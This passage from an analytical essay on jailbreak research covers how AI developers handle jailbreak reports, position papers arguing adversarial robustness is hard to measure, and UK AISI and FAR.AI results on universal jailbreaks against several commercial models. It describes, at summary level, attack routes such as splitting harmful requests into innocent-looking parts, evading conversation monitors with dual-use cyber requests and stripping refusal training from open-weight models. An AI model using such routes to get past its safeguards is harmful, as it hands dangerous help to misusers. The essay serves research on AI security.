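| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply |
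| Meta | No dedicated route | The company excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year, share jailbreak data with one another, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports, alert every affected company at once, and help researchers publish after a limited delay. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to the same centre, but it is at an early stage and companies can choose not to engage.

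Both men have an interest in the matter, since Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper has had a report ignored. Google disagrees, arguing that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. This is close to Rando's point that a patch leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. But a patch can protect people in the meantime, and Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that one reported example may be enough to block many similar attacks.

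Better reporting routes might also reduce the number of papers Rando complains about. A researcher who finds a minor variation on a known jailbreak can get public credit by publishing it, but reporting it often leads to no reply or a non-disclosure agreement. This makes Rando's advice hard to follow for someone whose finding is unoriginal but dangerous.

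## How other researchers responded, and whether models have become safer

In the ICLR Blogposts version of the essay, Rando writes that it has sparked valuable discussions, but few of them seem to have happened in print. Papers or posts that dispute the essay by name are hard to find. Readers have only Rando's wording of objections from unnamed colleagues, and can't tell how many people held each view. The lack of published rebuttals is weak evidence of agreement, because researchers rarely write formal replies to blog posts, and those who think incremental jailbreak papers are worthwhile can keep writing them instead of replying.

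Some people reached similar views without mentioning Rando. In *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, the pseudonymous blogger jeybird248 would rather fund ten new papers on how models work internally than a hundred more that beat "attack X on benchmark Y". But the blogger thinks reviewers already ask too much of defence papers. An attack paper needs only one attack that works, while researchers whose defence blocks 95% of attacks have to justify missing the other 5%. jeybird248 has spoken to several researchers who left defence work for this reason.

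Rando wants a high bar for defences. The blogger accepts the need for rigorous testing, but would value a defence that stops 60% of known attacks if its authors explained why it fails on the rest. These positions are mostly compatible if Rando's bar applies to how carefully researchers test a defence rather than how much it blocks, though reviewers may not always separate the two demands.

### The position paper

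Rando answered the objection about progress at length in a position paper with Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr. They posted it in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The second title is stronger than the text. In the abstract, they warn that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and they later accept that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones.

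They start from adversarial images. In the standard version of that problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most, say, 8/255 of its full range. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with every value in δ between −8/255 and 8/255

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Researchers can compute every part of this, and software can follow the slope of the loss towards a damaging δ. Even so, they have not solved the problem in a decade of trying. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be:

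maximise harm(M(p)), over every possible prompt p

where M is the model. Nobody has a formula for harm, and nothing limits p.

Rando and colleagues' first claim is that such problems are harder to define. The limit on pixel changes made sense because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a cat for a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" hasn't failed, so the changes have to stay small. A language model should never give certain kinds of help, whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the prompt. Researchers now also consider attackers who retrain the model or remove parts of it. This would have been pointless to study with classifiers, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

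They also claim that the problems are harder to solve. Text comes in separate units, so attack software can't adjust it smoothly as it can a pixel, and the software has to aim at some computable stand-in for harm. Defense is also harder. When an attack has a fixed limit, defenders can sometimes prove that no change within the limit will alter the classifier's answer. Without a limit, they rely on measures such as training against known attacks, adding filters, or randomly altering the input, and nobody can calculate a guarantee for any of these.

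Finally, they claim that the results are harder to evaluate, because LLM judges make errors and companies update closed models without announcing it. Two teams testing the "same" model a month apart may therefore be testing different systems.

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties and check six research areas against them. Six of the difficulties apply to jailbreaks. The other, deciding where one piece of training data ends and another begins, matters more for research on making models forget things. The same six apply to prompt injection, but there the attacker often has a concrete goal, such as getting an agent to send an email, and researchers can check whether the agent sent it.

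This is a good explanation of why progress would be hard to achieve and hard to see. It is not much evidence about whether progress has happened, because the paper consists of case studies and argument, with no measurements of its own. Rando and colleagues do discuss four opposing views:

- **The field has finally moved on to the right problem.** On this view, the old image problem was a toy, and the new difficulties come from facing real attackers. Rando and colleagues hardly contest this. They say that researchers could have set themselves toy versions of jailbreaking, for example by limiting how much of a sentence the attacker may change, but have largely chosen not to.
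- **Jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images.** A classifier has to call guacamole "guacamole" and never call a cat that. A language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it difficult to say what "never" would cover.
- **Several layers of defence may make failures rare enough.** They agree that layers protect users, but argue that complex, secretive systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
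- **Models are already getting more secure.** They think this may be true of ordinary attacks, while worst-case robustness has barely improved.

### Is competition the problem?

For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend formal problems on which researchers can measure progress. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues made a similar case the same month in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They blame the past decade's poor record on researchers who optimised target metrics while neglecting rigorous, standardised evaluation. This led to improvised defences that seemed to work but failed when retested. They want simpler objectives, repeatable experiments on open models, and shared leaderboards.

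The two groups are connected through Stephen Casper, who had commented on drafts of Rando's essay and co-wrote the second paper. Schwinn and colleagues promised to assess after a year or more whether the field had improved, but they do not appear to have published that assessment yet.

Rando complains that jailbreaks have become another ImageNet, but ImageNet was a well-defined problem with a shared leaderboard. If he and Schwinn both want more problems like that, competition can't be the only thing wrong with jailbreak research.

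Much of the problem lies in how attacks are measured. Four researchers worked on both the Schwinn paper and the critique by Beyer and colleagues, which traced noise through every stage of a safety evaluation, from choosing requests to judging answers. When teams compete on a noisy score, the winner is often just lucky. But a perfectly reliable score wouldn't fully satisfy Rando, because it also matters what the competition rewards. A real gain of five points from one more role-play story would still teach readers very little.

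To see this, let s(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. In the papers Rando dislikes, researchers try to raise s(a, d) against a model that everyone already knows to be weak. A leaderboard could instead rank each defence by the worst result anyone has obtained against it:

score(d) = the highest s(a, d) over all attacks submitted so far

Raising the attack success rate against a defence from 80% to 85% would leave it near the bottom of the ranking, but raising it from 3% to 70% would change the ranking, and its users would learn something important. This contest would therefore reward roughly what Rando asks researchers to do, which is to break systems that are supposed to be robust. It still wouldn't explain why an attack worked. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) tries to address part of that problem in its jailbreak benchmark by sorting attacks by mechanism before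 choosing which to include. If done well, this should prevent ten versions of one trick from being counted as ten weaknesses.

A precise problem doesn't guarantee good research either. Researchers working on image classifiers had one for years and still published defences that failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. But they could settle whether a defence worked, because when Tramèr and colleagues broke one, both sides agreed on what accuracy meant. Two teams that disagree about whether an answer is harmful have no comparable standard.

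### From minutes to hours

The best evidence for progress up to the end of 2025 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* described tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the system to answer requests related to biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the first system, because an attack that was already public worked on it. It took more than 7 hours on the second, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

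That is about a fortyfold increase, measured in real attempts to break the systems by people who adapted to what they found. But UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different developers, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on these tests, said that his team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric".

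The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Davies accepted that there had been real progress but thought the field was "a long way from cracking it", because attackers were improving too.

Models didn't become harder to break just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the gains mainly to deliberate effort, including extra safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks. This partly supports Rando, who credited most of the improvement to closed systems with many components. But extra safety training changes the model itself, so not all the gains come from the components around it.

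### Two models that held, and two that didn't

By July 2026, some models could withstand a large collection of known jailbreak techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI compared four commercial models using 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, public code and online forums. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations that seemed likely to work.

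Each attack was first tested on a small set of harmful requests, and only attacks that succeeded on at least half of them moved on to a larger set. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. By the final stage, there were 72 requests in each area. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

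| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be luck, but many attacks could still work despite the zeros. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the random search alone can't rule out about 300,000 working attacks. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely.

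The scoring may also have missed a few successful attacks. In a check of 600 answers, the automatic judges missed 23.6% of those that people had labelled as jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely above the threshold. The judges must have done better on the strongest attacks, because hundreds passed the threshold against Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues don't think the errors affect the comparison between models, and they are probably right because the gaps are so wide.

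The test also bears on Rando's distinction between new vulnerabilities and better attacks. The expert's attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but mostly in the same areas of the same models (the correlation was 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively rather than finding different ones. By Rando's standard, this result isn't academically interesting. But Grok's developer would surely want to know that 77% of a competent attacker's attempts would work against the model, when random testing put the figure at 6%.

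Newer models were not safer in every respect. None of the expert's biological attacks worked on Grok 4.5, while ten had worked on Grok 4.3, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that someone refused by one model can try another, so the public's safety depends heavily on the least protected of the capable models available.

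### Whether adaptive attackers still get through

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, and UK AISI's tests show how much that matters. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's published safety documentation.

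These results are compatible with FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it countered the attacks testers reported, and FAR.AI ran its test after launch with a fixed list of attacks. This fits Rando and colleagues' distinction between ordinary attacks and the worst case, since the model resisted known attacks but skilled people who adapted to it kept finding ways past its safeguards.

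The evidence on Claude Fable 5 is harder to interpret. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the model returned on 1 July 2026, after the export-control ban, with the reported jailbreak addressed, so FAR.AI tested it after the repair. Willison noted that Anthropic had called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Whether Fable 5 fits Rando's claim that every system had been broken "in some way or another" depends on how much a narrow failure counts.

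### How much the extra effort is worth

People usually judge security partly by how long a system resists attack. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with tools, for example, and safes are useful even though they can be broken into. By that standard, a system that takes 7 hours to break is better than one that takes 10 minutes, even though there has been very little progress towards systems that no attack can break.

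Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it, so seven hours of expert work may serve thousands of people until the developer notices. The time needed to find an attack is therefore most useful alongside how long the attack keeps working once people start using it, but neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI reports the latter.

A successful jailbreak may also be more useful to an attacker than it used to be, because the jailbroken model is now much more capable. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discussed research from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work at Anthropic in which the latest models lost almost no accuracy.

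Gleave is less pessimistic than Rando, although he was not responding to the essay. He has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, and for most of that time he was convinced that the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. To give such help, a model has to understand the harmful aim and keep working towards it for thousands of words without being flagged by a monitor. He estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models. UK AISI took hours, which suggests that his estimate is too high, at least for cyber requests from a team with its experience.

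Gleave's argument resembles the guacamole one and has the same weakness. A monitor can recognise a long, openly harmful conversation, but it has more trouble with requests that also have innocent uses. Gleave makes this exception himself. His main example is cyber, where malicious code can look much like ordinary system software. This may be why UK AISI kept breaking the cyber safeguards of models that did well in other areas. Rando and colleagues make a similar point about harmful requests split into harmless-looking parts.

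### What closed systems hide

Rando's other reply was that closed systems make progress harder to assess. UK AISI and FAR.AI have weakened this objection a little by testing closed products from outside and finding large differences between them. They can say much less about which safeguard caused those differences, or whether it would work in another system. UK AISI, a government institute with special access, could not confirm how well OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5 worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. A university group would have little chance of checking such a repair. Rando and Carlini both worked at Anthropic by the time ICML published their paper, so they were criticising a kind of secrecy that their own employer practises.

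Open-weight models are much easier to study, but defenders have made less progress in protecting them. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI left these models out of the first version of its leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.
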